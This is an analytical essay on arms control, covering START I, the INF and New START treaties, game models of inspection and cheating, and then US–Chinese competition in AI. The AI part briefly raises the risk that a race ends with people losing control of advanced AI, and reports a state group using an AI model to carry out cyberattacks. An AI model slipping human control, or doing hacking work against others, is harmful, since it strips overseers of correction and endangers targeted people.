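This is a strong objection to the claim that Reagan left Gorbachev no alternative. Brezhnev, Andropov and Chernenko faced many of the same difficulties as Gorbachev but chose differently. However, Brown's argument depends on the military balance at the time, while Soviet planners worried about the future one. Most of their ICBMs were already vulnerable to an American first strike, as Podvig found, and the United States was developing more accurate missiles. The Soviet Union may also have been unable to afford parity for much longer. Brown's objection is most convincing for 1985 to 1987, when Gorbachev could have continued the competition, and less convincing for 1991, when he needed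 Western money.

SDI probably did less to bring the Soviets to negotiate than its supporters claim. If fear of missile defences had driven them, they should have held out for limits on those defences. Instead they halved their heavy missiles without getting such limits, even though a defence could stop a smaller Soviet force more easily. Either they had come to fear SDI less or they needed a treaty too much to insist. SDI's clearest effect on the talks was to prevent an agreement at Reykjavik.

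### Did Washington negotiate for advantage?

In *Negotiating Primacy*, the historian James Cameron focuses on who gained from the treaty. He argues that Reagan and Bush adopted Schelling and Halperin's idea of strategic stability, a balance in which neither side gains by striking first, and redefined it to suit American forces. If he is right, we would expect the treaty to have cut the weapons in which the Soviets were strong and spared those in which the Americans were strong, and we would expect American officials to have understood this.

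Reagan did not mention stability when he first proposed START in November 1981. By the following spring a popular campaign to freeze nuclear weapons was endangering his programmes in Congress. His secretary of state, Alexander Haig, told him he needed a dramatic proposal to put him "on the side of the Angels". A few weeks later Reagan called for cuts in the "most destabilizing" weapons, above all the largest ICBMs. The administration described its own new missiles as stabilising because they would be hard for the Soviets to destroy, and said much less about how well they could destroy Soviet ones.

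The final treaty was much closer to the American opening position than to the Soviet one.

| Issue | American position, 1985 | Soviet position, 1985 | START I, 1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile defence | No new limits | New limits as a condition of cuts | No new limits |
| Heavy ICBMs | Special cuts | No special cuts | Halved |
| Sea-launched cruise missiles | No limits | Ban above 600 km | A separate pledge to deploy no more than 880 nuclear ones, without verification |
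| Air-launched cruise missiles | Allow | Ban above 600 km | Allowed, with generous counting rules |
| Mobile ICBMs | Ban | Allow | Allowed, with limits |

The private records support Cameron. In one analysis, the Soviets complained that American proposals would wreck the structure of their forces and leave the American structure alone. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Reagan, "We want to affect their force structure."

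American officials objected to Soviet mobile ICBMs because the United States had "no ability to effectively target" them. Yet the officials admitted among themselves that mobile missiles could survive an attack much better than missiles in silos, which should have made the mobile ones stabilising. A government that wanted both sides to be able to retaliate would have welcomed them.

Comparing opening bids with the result can exaggerate how one-sided a bargain was, because negotiators often ask for more than they expect to get. The United States did drop its proposed ban on mobile missiles. The heavy ICBMs were also a reasonable target for cuts by Schelling and Halperin's standard, as Cameron accepts, because they were dangerous and easy to destroy. Experts in the Soviet Foreign Ministry wanted to move away from them for that reason. The language of stability, which Cameron calls "window dressing",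 described at least one change that officials on both sides thought would make the Soviet force safer.

The treatment of sea-launched cruise missiles supports both explanations. The United States refused to limit them in the treaty, but in September 1991 it unilaterally took the nuclear ones out of routine service. It had been at least as concerned with protecting the conventional ones. In October 1990 Secretary of State James Baker told his Soviet counterpart that Iraq's invasion of Kuwait showed why the United States needed to keep its non-nuclear options.

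The pursuit of advantage explains the terms of START I better than it explains why Moscow accepted them. Gorbachev knew how unequal the exchange was, and complained to Baker that American concessions were "just sunflower seeds". At first he hoped that Western public opinion would force Washington to compromise. Cameron thinks Gorbachev assumed that American leaders were under as much pressure as he was, even though the antinuclear movement had already passed its peak. Later, the Soviet economy made it harder for him to hold out.

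### Did the rivalry have to ease first?

Arms control probably cannot end a rivalry by itself, since the agreements of the 1970s did too little to calm the one between the superpowers. But the rivalry did not have to end before serious arms control was possible. The two governments concluded the INF Treaty in 1987, when Soviet troops still occupied Eastern Europe and were fighting in Afghanistan.

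The order of events suggests that something had to change before arms control could succeed, but much less than the whole relationship between the two countries. Gorbachev had already decided that small advantages in the nuclear balance were not worth their cost. That made the INF Treaty possible, and the treaty may in turn have made it easier for him to reduce his army. START I was signed much later, in 1991, after communist governments had fallen across Eastern Europe and Germany had reunited, and five months before the Soviet Union dissolved. It is hard to see how START I could have ended a conflict that was already nearly over, and a Congressional Budget Office assessment that year said that greater events had overshadowed the treaty.

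The United States kept competing throughout, and the talks succeeded because the Soviet Union became willing to accept unequal terms. The breakthrough therefore offers little guidance for two states that both want an advantage. It is equally weak evidence that firmness will eventually make any rival give way, because the Soviet concessions depended heavily on Gorbachev.

### What became of the agreements

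Nearly all of these limits have since disappeared. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 to build wider missile defences. When Moscow signed START I, it had warned that it might treat such a withdrawal as grounds for leaving that treaty. Russia instead renounced START II, a 1993 agreement that would have banned all ICBMs with multiple warheads. But in 2002 Vladimir Putin agreed to reduce each side's long-range arsenal to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads, so the American withdrawal did not immediately set off a race to build more warheads.

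The INF Treaty lasted until 2019. According to the U.S. Department of Defense, the United States accused Russia in 2014 of violating it and later identified the weapon as the 9M729, a ground-launched cruise missile. The United States suspended its obligations on 2 February 2019, Russia did the same a month later, and the U.S. withdrawal took effect on 2 August. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, the treaty had never covered missiles launched from ships or aircraft. Both countries therefore already had legal ways to hit the same targets.

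New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in 2010, was the last agreement left. It allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, saying he could not admit American inspectors while NATO sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine, but he promised to respect the treaty's limits.

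New START expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did too, but Donald Trump did not take up the offer. The Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026) reports that American officials wanted China in any new treaty. China, which had more than 600 warheads, refused to take part. In Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Thomas DiNanno, an American under secretary of state, says that extending New START would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible. Russia replied that a wider treaty should also cover Britain and France, much as the Soviets had demanded in 1981. In *New START Treaty Not Extended Due to US Desire* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations in Geneva says that the treaty lapsed because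 of Washington's position on its own nuclear capability.

According to the Kremlin, American and Russian negotiators agreed the day after the treaty expired that new talks should start quickly. Six months later the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) that there was still no dialogue. On 28 September the Kremlin's spokesman said the talks should have begun "yesterday", as DeCamp reports in *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026).

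On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They repeated Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 statement that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. They set no timetable, and Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

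Trump said that morning that China had asked whether the United States would give up 2,000 weapons if China stopped its build-up. He said this would be hard for him. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) points out that Xi's statement left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will negotiate.

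## When does an agreement hold if one side wants an advantage?

Gorbachev was an unusual negotiating partner because he had stopped caring about small advantages. A rival that still wants to be ahead may also keep to an agreement if it expects the other side to catch any cheating early enough to respond, in which case the other side doesn't have to trust it.

### The inspection game

Suppose an advantage-seeker values mutual restraint at 4 and undetected cheating at 5. If the other side detects the cheating in time, it resumes building, and the resulting race is worth 2 to the cheater. If p is the chance of timely detection, cheating is worth 5(1 − p) + 2p on average, or 5 − 3p. The state therefore complies if p is at least one third.

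The more a side could gain by cheating, the higher the chance of detection must be to deter it. If successful cheating is worth 11, perhaps because it would produce a weapon that could disarm the rival, cheating is worth 11 − 9p on average, where p is the chance of detection. That chance must then be at least seven ninths, or about 78 percent. Certain detection would deter cheating however large the potential gain, because the cheater could expect only an arms race.

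The chance of detection needed to deter cheating also depends on how the cheater would fare in a race. Suppose the prize is again 5. If the other side could rearm so quickly that a race was worth only 1 to the cheater, a one-quarter chance would be enough. If the cheater valued the race at 3, the chance would have to be one half. A state that values the race at more than 4 prefers racing to restraint, so it loses nothing if inspectors catch it. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, calls this situation Deadlock. He repeats the political scientist Harrison Wagner's advice that scholars should ask whether the two sides had any common interest before asking why cooperation failed. Weisiger (2024), in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, likewise asks why adversaries would negotiate at all before asking how they could enforce a deal.

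This calculation covers a single round, but most agreements run for years, so a cheater that is caught also loses the benefits of restraint in later years. Suppose that detecting a single act of cheating would lead to racing this year and for the next five. With a prize of 5, a one-in-thirteen chance of detection is then enough to deter a state from cheating. Repetition helps much less if cheating brings a lasting lead, because the prize then also lasts for years.

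The calculation also assumes that there are no false alarms. If a compliant state still faces a 10 percent chance of a false accusation that starts a race, compliance is worth less, and the necessary chance of detection rises from one third to 40 percent. False alarms also make it hard to tell whether an accused state has cheated. Suppose 10 of every 100 states cheat, and monitoring detects 80 percent of the cheats but wrongly flags 10 percent of the other states. Then 8 cheats and 9 compliant states will be accused, so more than half of the accusations will be false.

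Finally, the balance of power may shift while the agreement is in force. A 50 percent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the prize is 5, but not if a new technology raises the prize to 11. The treaty can therefore stop working even if the inspections and both governments' aims stay the same.

### Why states refuse inspectors

Inspectors can detect cheating, but Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states often refuse to admit them because an inspection thorough enough to reveal cheating may also show a rival how to attack or outbuild the inspected state.

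In their model, one state can arm in secret while the other watches and can respond with war or a build-up of its own. Leaving out the discount they apply to future benefits, the first state will comply if

[λ + t(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

λ is the chance that a secret effort succeeds within a given period, and t is the chance that monitoring reveals an effort that has not yet succeeded. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, which is the most the deal can offer as a reward for complying. G is how much better off the new weapons would leave the cheater than punishment would, and k is the cost of the effort. The left side is the reward the cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is what it can expect to gain.

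Suppose S is 10, G is 40 and k is 1. If a secret effort has a 10 percent chance of succeeding in each period, monitoring must have at least a 22 percent chance of revealing it. If the chance of success doubles to 20 percent, the required chance of detection rises to about 63 percent. Weapons that a state can build quickly therefore need much closer monitoring.

But the inspected state will accept only limited monitoring. If inspectors learn where its weapons are or how weak its defences have become, the other side may gain more by exploiting that knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If one side needs more inspection than the other can safely allow, they can't reach a deal, even if both would have gained from one. In this model, a deal would always be possible if inspection revealed only whether a state was complying, however tempting it was to cheat.

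Some weapons are much easier to inspect than others. Reactors and enrichment plants, which produce the material for nuclear bombs, are large and few. Turning the material into a weapon is a smaller job that a state could disguise as ordinary explosives testing at a military base. To check that nobody was doing it, inspectors would have to visit many bases and would see other secrets there.

In the most striking case, Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for hiding the weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials worry that the inspectors' requests would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign that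 he was hiding weapons. They had some reason to, because Iraq had concealed real programmes for years, but they underestimated how dangerous the inspections were for him.

The theory also fits the years between the world wars. The great powers limited large warships without inspections, since nobody could secretly build a battleship. They did not limit aircraft, because factories could switch from civilian to military production. Inspectors might have detected such a switch, but British leaders did not want France to discover "the bareness of the cupboard", as the head of the navy put it.

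The Cold War evidence is less clear. Coe and Vaynman compare SALT I with a freeze on missiles and bombers that the United States proposed in 1964. The freeze needed inspectors, which the Soviets refused, while better satellites made it possible to check SALT I without them. But a freeze in 1964 would also have left the Soviet Union far behind, and the Soviets may have accepted SALT I because they had caught up.

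A government may propose inspections without wanting an agreement. American negotiators sometimes asked for inspections that their own side would not have accepted, confident that the Soviets would refuse. It is therefore hard to tell whether the United States demanded inspectors in the 1970 MIRV talks because it needed them or because it wanted to avoid a ban.

Coe and Vaynman doubt that the desire for superiority can by itself prevent a deal. Even a state that wants to be ahead should prefer to spend less getting there, so it should accept a treaty that gives it the lead it would have won by racing. START I was partly such a bargain. But the argument holds only if the two sides roughly agree on who would win a race. If each expects to come out ahead, no treaty can give both what they expect from racing.

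### Restraint without a treaty

States can also limit weapons without signing an agreement. In tacit bargaining, a government uses its own actions to influence a rival, for instance by delaying a weapon in the hope that the rival will do the same. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compared tacit bargaining with negotiation and with simple unilateral action. They took their examples from arms races that did not lead to war, including the Anglo-French naval rivalry of the mid-nineteenth century and the race between Argentina and Chile from 1890 to 1902.

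Tacit bargaining did little to end several of these races. Argentina and Chile signed a treaty limiting their navies. Britain and France settled their colonial disputes in 1904 and soon both worried about Germany. The United States, Britain and Japan negotiated naval limits at Washington in 1922. These cases suggest that tacit restraint seldom ends a race without a formal agreement or a change in the political relationship. They are weak evidence of how often tacit restraint fails, because the sample leaves out races that ended in war. The sample includes the Anglo-German naval race only because it dates the end of that race to 1912, two years before the countries fought each other.

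According to Downs and colleagues, a rival may miss or misread a gesture because its intelligence is poor, because it suspects a trick, or because the government making the gesture does not fully control its own armed forces. Even a purely defensive step has uncertain effects. If one side's defences make each enemy weapon 10 percent less effective, the enemy may buy fewer weapons because each does less for its price, or more because it needs more to do the same job.

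A follow-up article, *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, used simulations to compare strategies against different rivals. One kind of rival copied the other side's last move, another kept building whatever happened, and a third answered a concession with a smaller one. The simulated states were also biased in judging each other's behaviour. According to a footnote, a larger bias would make tacit bargaining "almost impossible", and assuming a smaller one would be historically naive. Tacit restraint therefore depends on accurate perception, which rivals lack according to the spiral model.

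The article also cites a 1985 proposal by the American physicist Richard Garwin. The United States would temporarily put half its nuclear forces out of action by sending submarines to the Antarctic, storing bombers and piling 20 metres of earth on missile silos. If the Soviets did the same within six weeks, both sides would make the change permanent. The plan was clever because satellites could have seen much of it and the United States could have reversed it. But Soviet planners would have had to take the submarines' whereabouts largely on trust.

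The superpowers tried informal restraint. From late 1958 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons while they negotiated a ban. In September 1961 the Soviets resumed with a large series of tests that they must have been preparing for some time. They broke no treaty, but Americans who had trusted the pause felt cheated. In September 1991 George H. W. Bush withdrew most American short-range nuclear weapons, and Gorbachev announced similar steps about a week later. These reductions worked better, partly because neither leader had much use for the weapons any more. But nobody inspected them, and Russia kept many of its short-range weapons.

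UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that unilateral measures are quicker and more flexible than treaties but usually lack cooperative monitoring. They therefore suit a rival that is only waiting for a sign of good faith, but a rival that wants an advantage can welcome the other side's restraint and keep building weapons.

### Checking SALT from outside

The SALT agreements worked much as one would expect from the inspection game. Missile silos took many months to build and were visible from space, so neither side could have added enough to matter before the other noticed. The two governments also promised not to deliberately hide their forces from each other's satellites. SALT II added a partial ban on encrypting the radio signals that missiles send during test flights. Each side used these signals to estimate how many warheads the other's missiles could release.

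The American and Soviet governments often could not tell from satellite photographs alone what the other side was doing. They took their questions to the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body they had set up in 1972, which met privately in Geneva. In 1973 the Americans asked about new Soviet silos that seemed suitable for missiles. The Soviets replied that these were launch-control posts, and American intelligence later agreed. The Soviets complained that shelters over Minuteman silos were blocking their satellites' view, and the Americans changed their practice. In 1976 the Soviets admitted that they had fallen behind in dismantling old launchers.

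In this period the commission handled ambiguity well, because both governments wanted the agreements to survive and could change course without public embarrassment. The commission could not punish either government. When the Americans asked about a Soviet air-defence radar that seemed to be tracking missiles during tests, the activity stopped, but by then the Soviets may have learned what they wanted.

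### Krasnoyarsk

In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge unfinished radar near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outwards, because one deep inside the country could help guide a missile defence. This radar was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east. The Soviets said it was for tracking objects in space. In 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that it violated the treaty, and the Soviets agreed to take it down.

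The inspection game seems to predict that nobody would attempt such a breach, since a building of that size was almost certain to be seen. The Soviets apparently chose the site mainly to save money, because one radar there could do the work of two in the far north. They may have hoped that the United States would believe their cover story or do little about the breach. Deterrence depends on the chance that the other side both notices and responds.

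The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which is generally sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect negotiations. The Krasnoyarsk radar case supports this only in part. The United States publicly accused the Soviets within a year and later said it would not conclude START while the radar stood. It did stay in the ABM Treaty, but leaving over one unfinished radar, which never went into service, would have freed the Soviets to build a full missile defence.

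The Soviets had their own complaint about new American radars in Greenland and Britain. The United States said it was only modernising radars that the treaty already allowed. The dispute was about what the treaty meant, so more photographs would not have settled it.

### The Soviet biological programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but does not provide for inspectors. A country that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had given up its biological weapons in 1969.

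The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then greatly expanded its biological weapons programme, much of it under an ostensibly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments began to grasp the scale of the programme only when one of its senior scientists defected in 1989. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992.

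This is the clearest breach in the Cold War record, and it is hard to explain as a misunderstanding of the treaty. It also counts against the idea that restraint encourages restraint. Yet some people who had worked in the programme later said they had assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have corrected this belief and deterred the Soviets, although a government that wanted the weapons anyway could have found another reason to build them.

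Inspections would have been difficult. The equipment that grows bacteria for weapons can also make vaccines, so inspectors would have needed close access to laboratories with military and commercial secrets. In 1991, after the defection, the United States opposed stronger monitoring under the convention, largely to protect its biodefence work.

### Inspectors at the factory gate

The INF Treaty had to cover missiles on vehicles, which satellites could easily lose track of. The United States at first demanded inspections at any time and in any place. As an agreement became more likely, American officials realised that Soviet inspectors would have the same rights in the United States. They concluded that they could not accept their own proposal, because the inspectors might learn about stealth technology or advanced radar.

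The Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk also posed a problem, because it made the SS-25, which the treaty allowed, and had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned. The two had nearly identical first stages. The Americans developed an X-ray scanner that could measure a missile's second stage inside its closed container as it left the factory, so their inspectors could check for SS-20s without learning much about the SS-25. Soviet inspectors watched the gate of a factory in Utah. Each side also visited the other's declared bases, sometimes at short notice, and watched the other destroy its missiles.

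Soviet leaders had meanwhile decided that inspections would do less harm than they had feared. Coe and Vaynman report that the leaders came to think the generals were mainly hiding waste and incompetence. This supports the idea that both technology and a new view of the risks made inspection possible, but the view changed when a new leader took over.

The inspections could not have found every hidden missile, but they did not need to. Both countries still had thousands of other nuclear weapons, so a few secret SS-20s would have made little difference. Eliminating all nuclear weapons would require much closer inspection, since a handful of hidden bombs could then be decisive.

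### Using what a treaty allows

Inspectors cannot stop a state from doing what a treaty permits, even if the other side hoped the treaty would prevent it. SALT I permitted the American and Soviet MIRVs of the 1970s and the large Soviet SS-19 missile. The National Institute for Public Policy (2021) cites General Nikolai Detinov, a leading figure in Soviet arms control, as saying that the ABM Treaty freed resources for the next generation of MIRVed ICBMs. If so, the treaty helped the Soviets compete in offensive missiles without violating its terms.

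A state can also combine permitted activities to produce a forbidden weapon. According to American intelligence, Russia first tested the 9M729 cruise missile over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which the INF Treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. It then tested the same missile from a mobile launcher at a range below the treaty's limits. Together, the tests allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia denied that the missile could fly that far. The treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, as the treaty specified.

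Calling all of these cases "cheating" obscures what would have helped in each. Closer monitoring and a credible response could have discouraged the biological programme. Resolving the quarrel over the radars in Greenland and Britain required clearer wording or a trusted place to discuss it. Preventing the MIRV build-up required a different treaty.

### What each side should be ready to do

The two sides can sign the same treaty for different reasons. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes agreements that seek disarmament, stability or advantage, and argues that the Nixon administration combined these purposes in the ABM Treaty. Such a treaty lasts only as long as both sides think it serves their purposes.

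The parties must also be able to respond if an agreement fails. David Cooper, a former Pentagon official, goes further and recommends "arms racing to arms control", in which the United States builds up until Russia and China accept limits. In *Roundtable 13-9* (Wirtz, Gallagher and colleagues, 2022), Nancy Gallagher objects that this would probably make both countries less interested in measures that protect each side's ability to retaliate. The inspection game supports being ready to build more strongly than it supports a buildup. A state that keeps its factories and laboratories ready can make a race unattractive to a cheater, but if the state is already racing, its rival has little left to lose by cheating.

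The table sets out what follows from error, from well-founded uncertainty and from the pursuit of advantage.

| Measure | If each side misreads the other | If neither can be sure of the other | If the rival wants an advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals | Explain your own programmes and acknowledge the rival's fears | Make a sacrifice that an advantage-seeker would be unwilling to make | Discount gestures that cost the rival little |
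| Transparency | Share information about forces and plans to correct mistakes | Exchange enough information to build confidence | Show compliance but protect secrets that would help an attacker |
| Unilateral restraint | Try it early, since the rival may only be reacting | Take visible steps that you can reverse | Give up only what you can do without if the rival does not follow |
| Equal or traded limits | Set equal limits, especially on weapons that threaten a first strike | Introduce equal limits in stages, so that betrayal is survivable | Trade limits on different weapons, and close the loopholes that matter most |
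| Inspection | Use it to disprove false fears | Use it to give early warning | Make detection likely enough to outweigh the prize |
| Readiness to resume building | Keep it modest and explain it, because it may look like a plan to break out of the limits | Keep enough to recover if the rival cheats | Keep it credible, and make sure the rival knows about it |

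## What drives the US–Chinese competition in AI?

A government that wants to ease an arms race needs to know why its rival is competing. Evidence about why the United States and China compete in artificial intelligence (AI) is limited. Both governments' internal records are closed, so analysts must rely on public statements, trade rules and the behaviour of companies.

Much of the argument is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Some strategists think the first country to build it could dominate the others. A government that believes this will find coming second intolerable, even if it does not want to dominate anyone.

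### Is China racing to superintelligence?

China may not be racing the United States to superintelligence, according to Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They find that China's public statements and actions are not those of a country trying to get there first, and they see none of the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of a Chinese drive for superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

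Chinese policy documents give this some support. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing, the political scientist Lu Chuanying compares the two countries' approaches to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match people at most mental tasks. He says China's strategy documents do not explicitly use the concept. American policy concentrates resources on ever more capable models, while Chinese policy builds networks of computing centres and spreads AI through industry and government.

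But China is ambitious. Its 2017 national plan, which Lu treats as the foundation of later policy, aimed to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Chinese companies may aim higher than the state. Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report of October 2025 that China was starting to talk about superintelligence.

It is also hard to tell whether China does not want to race or is unable to. AI models are trained and run on specialised chips, and the United States has restricted China's access to the best of them since October 2022. A Chinese government that badly wanted superintelligence but lacked the chips might also concentrate on applications. The evidence is therefore fairly good that China is not racing openly now, which is all that Rendall and colleagues claim, but it is a much weaker guide to what China would do with as many chips as it wanted.

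### How a false belief could come true

If Americans are wrong about China, their mistake could still cause the race they fear. Rendall and colleagues argue that China may feel compelled to race if it sees the United States racing.

The trust game shows why talk of a decisive prize matters. In the earlier example, a security-seeker needed a two-thirds chance that its rival would hold back before it would do the same. Suppose it now believes that the winner will control the loser, so that being left behind is worth −4 instead of 0. The chance it needs rises to six sevenths, or about 86 percent, even though it has learned nothing new about its rival.

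Rendall and colleagues emphasise another danger, which favours restraint. Building advanced AI safely takes longer than building it carelessly, so a race could end with people losing control of it. If that risk lowered the value of mutual racing from 2 to −1, the chance of the rival holding back that is needed to make restraint worthwhile would fall to 75 percent. If a race were as bad as defeat, at −4, restraint would be the better choice however small that chance.

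People who agree about Chinese motives can still disagree about whether to race if they differ on how bad each outcome would be. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who cannot accept falling behind might tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control".

In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), Paul Triolo, who studies Chinese technology policy, calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. He worries most about the period when one side seems close to AGI and the other cannot tell how close. Either might then consider attacking the other's data centres. Beijing might also move against Taiwan, which makes American companies' most advanced chips.

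Some Chinese scholars describe the competition in similar terms. Xiao Qian, deputy director of Tsinghua's security studies centre, finds in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* (2025) that it has many features of a security dilemma. She says that Beijing sees American chip controls as an attempt to contain China and preserve American hegemony, and she accepts that China's own industrial programmes made Washington wary. Her diagnosis suits the Chinese government, since it implies that the United States could ease the rivalry by relaxing its controls, but it could still be correct.

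Her colleague Qi Haotian disagrees in part. Writing about military AI in the Tsinghua collection, he accepts that each side's new systems push the other to match them. But he says the competition is "not simply" a security dilemma, because each side hopes to use the technology to shift the balance in its own favour, not merely to preserve the status quo. A Chinese scholar has little to gain from attributing this motive to his own government as well as to Washington, so his judgement deserves some weight. He is writing about the armed forces, though, and a country can want better weapons without trying to build superintelligence.

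### American officials want to stay ahead

American leaders say they want to win. Rendall and colleagues quote Donald Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and his promise that the United States will stay ahead of China and everyone else. His administration titled its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. A government that means this is an advantage-seeker, even if it wants the lead only for protection.

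American slogans about superintelligence are not reliable evidence of a plan to reach it first. Since 2026 American officials have used "super intelligence" as another name for AI in general, as VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* explains. When John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, speaks of American leadership in the race for super intelligence, he may mean only ordinary competition in AI, though officials in Beijing might take him literally.

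The chip controls are better evidence, because they cost American companies sales. In April 2025 Washington banned exports to China of the H20, a chip that the American company Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. It later allowed sales of the more powerful H200 on certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues infer that the United States has not consistently tried to race. The terms also suggest a commercial motive, since Trump asked for a quarter of the revenue from the H200 sales but did not ask for any limit on Chinese AI.

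On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the controls again. Chinese companies had been using foreign data centres to rent chips that they could not buy. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China more than a set amount of computing power. The requirement can also apply to chips already installed if a data centre starts serving such customers.

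VOA puts the limit at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Developers train the largest models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule restricts quantities far smaller than a race to superintelligence would require. A low limit makes it harder to split one big project among many small data centres, but it also affects ordinary business.

The rule also requires licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, because American officials suspect that companies there pass chips on to China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes an exception for customers with American headquarters. According to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), officials will consider applications for data centres case by case, so the rule is not a complete ban.

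The two governments describe the rule differently. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents it as closing a gap in existing restrictions. China's foreign ministry called it economic coercion that suppresses Chinese industry, as reported in Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures days before Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen, according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*.

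American domestic politics probably had much to do with the timing. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, the Chinese scholar Chen Hong blames political pressure and rivalry between government departments. But short-term politics cannot explain the policy as a whole, which began under Joe Biden and has continued, with reversals, under Trump.

The chip controls are consistent with both fear and the pursuit of advantage, because a government would restrict chips whether it feared a Chinese lead or wanted dominance for its own sake. A better test is whether Washington would give up its lead in chips in exchange for limits it could verify. Nothing Trump has said suggests that he would.

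### Does Beijing want limits in order to cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) attribute a much more hostile motive to China in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, a paper for the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China favours AI arms control because "Beijing intends to cheat" and knows that American law would oblige the United States to comply.

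Dodge and Hochberg cite no source for this intention, and their supporting evidence is indirect. They say that China enjoys the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and they compare its likely conduct with that of Germany under the Treaty of Versailles and of the Soviet Union in the Cold War. They also describe a cyber-espionage campaign that the AI company Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group used one of Anthropic's models to do 80 to 90 percent of the work in attacks on about 30 targets, and breached about four. Dodge and Hochberg disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section of their paper describing this case.

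The trade record is relevant because a government that evades its commitments in one field may do so in another. But the paper illustrates it mainly with a single article on the decline of the American telecommunications equipment industry. The espionage case shows that Chinese agencies will use AI against other countries, but it is little evidence of whether they would break an AI treaty, because no such treaty existed. The Soviet record is mixed, since Moscow secretly violated the ban on biological weapons but kept to the SALT ceilings on launchers.

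Their other argument is better and does not depend on cheating. China is behind in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would benefit from an agreement that slowed the United States. But the benefit depends on the kind of limit. A ceiling at the current American level would let China catch up legally. A freeze on both sides' present capabilities would preserve the American lead, much as the freeze Washington proposed in 1964 would have kept the Soviet Union behind. China's choice between a ceiling and a freeze would therefore be better evidence of its motives than its general support for international rules, although even a state seeking security might refuse a freeze that left it in second place.

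Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to move as fast as possible on AI and keep "escalation dominance", the ability to prevail at every level of a conflict. They speak only for themselves, but if Washington took their advice, Chinese officials who feared that the United States wanted superiority would be right.

### Slowing down while keeping a lead

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants both restraint and a lead. In his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", he proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally, according to the news agency ANI. Anthropic promised to take the first step on its own.

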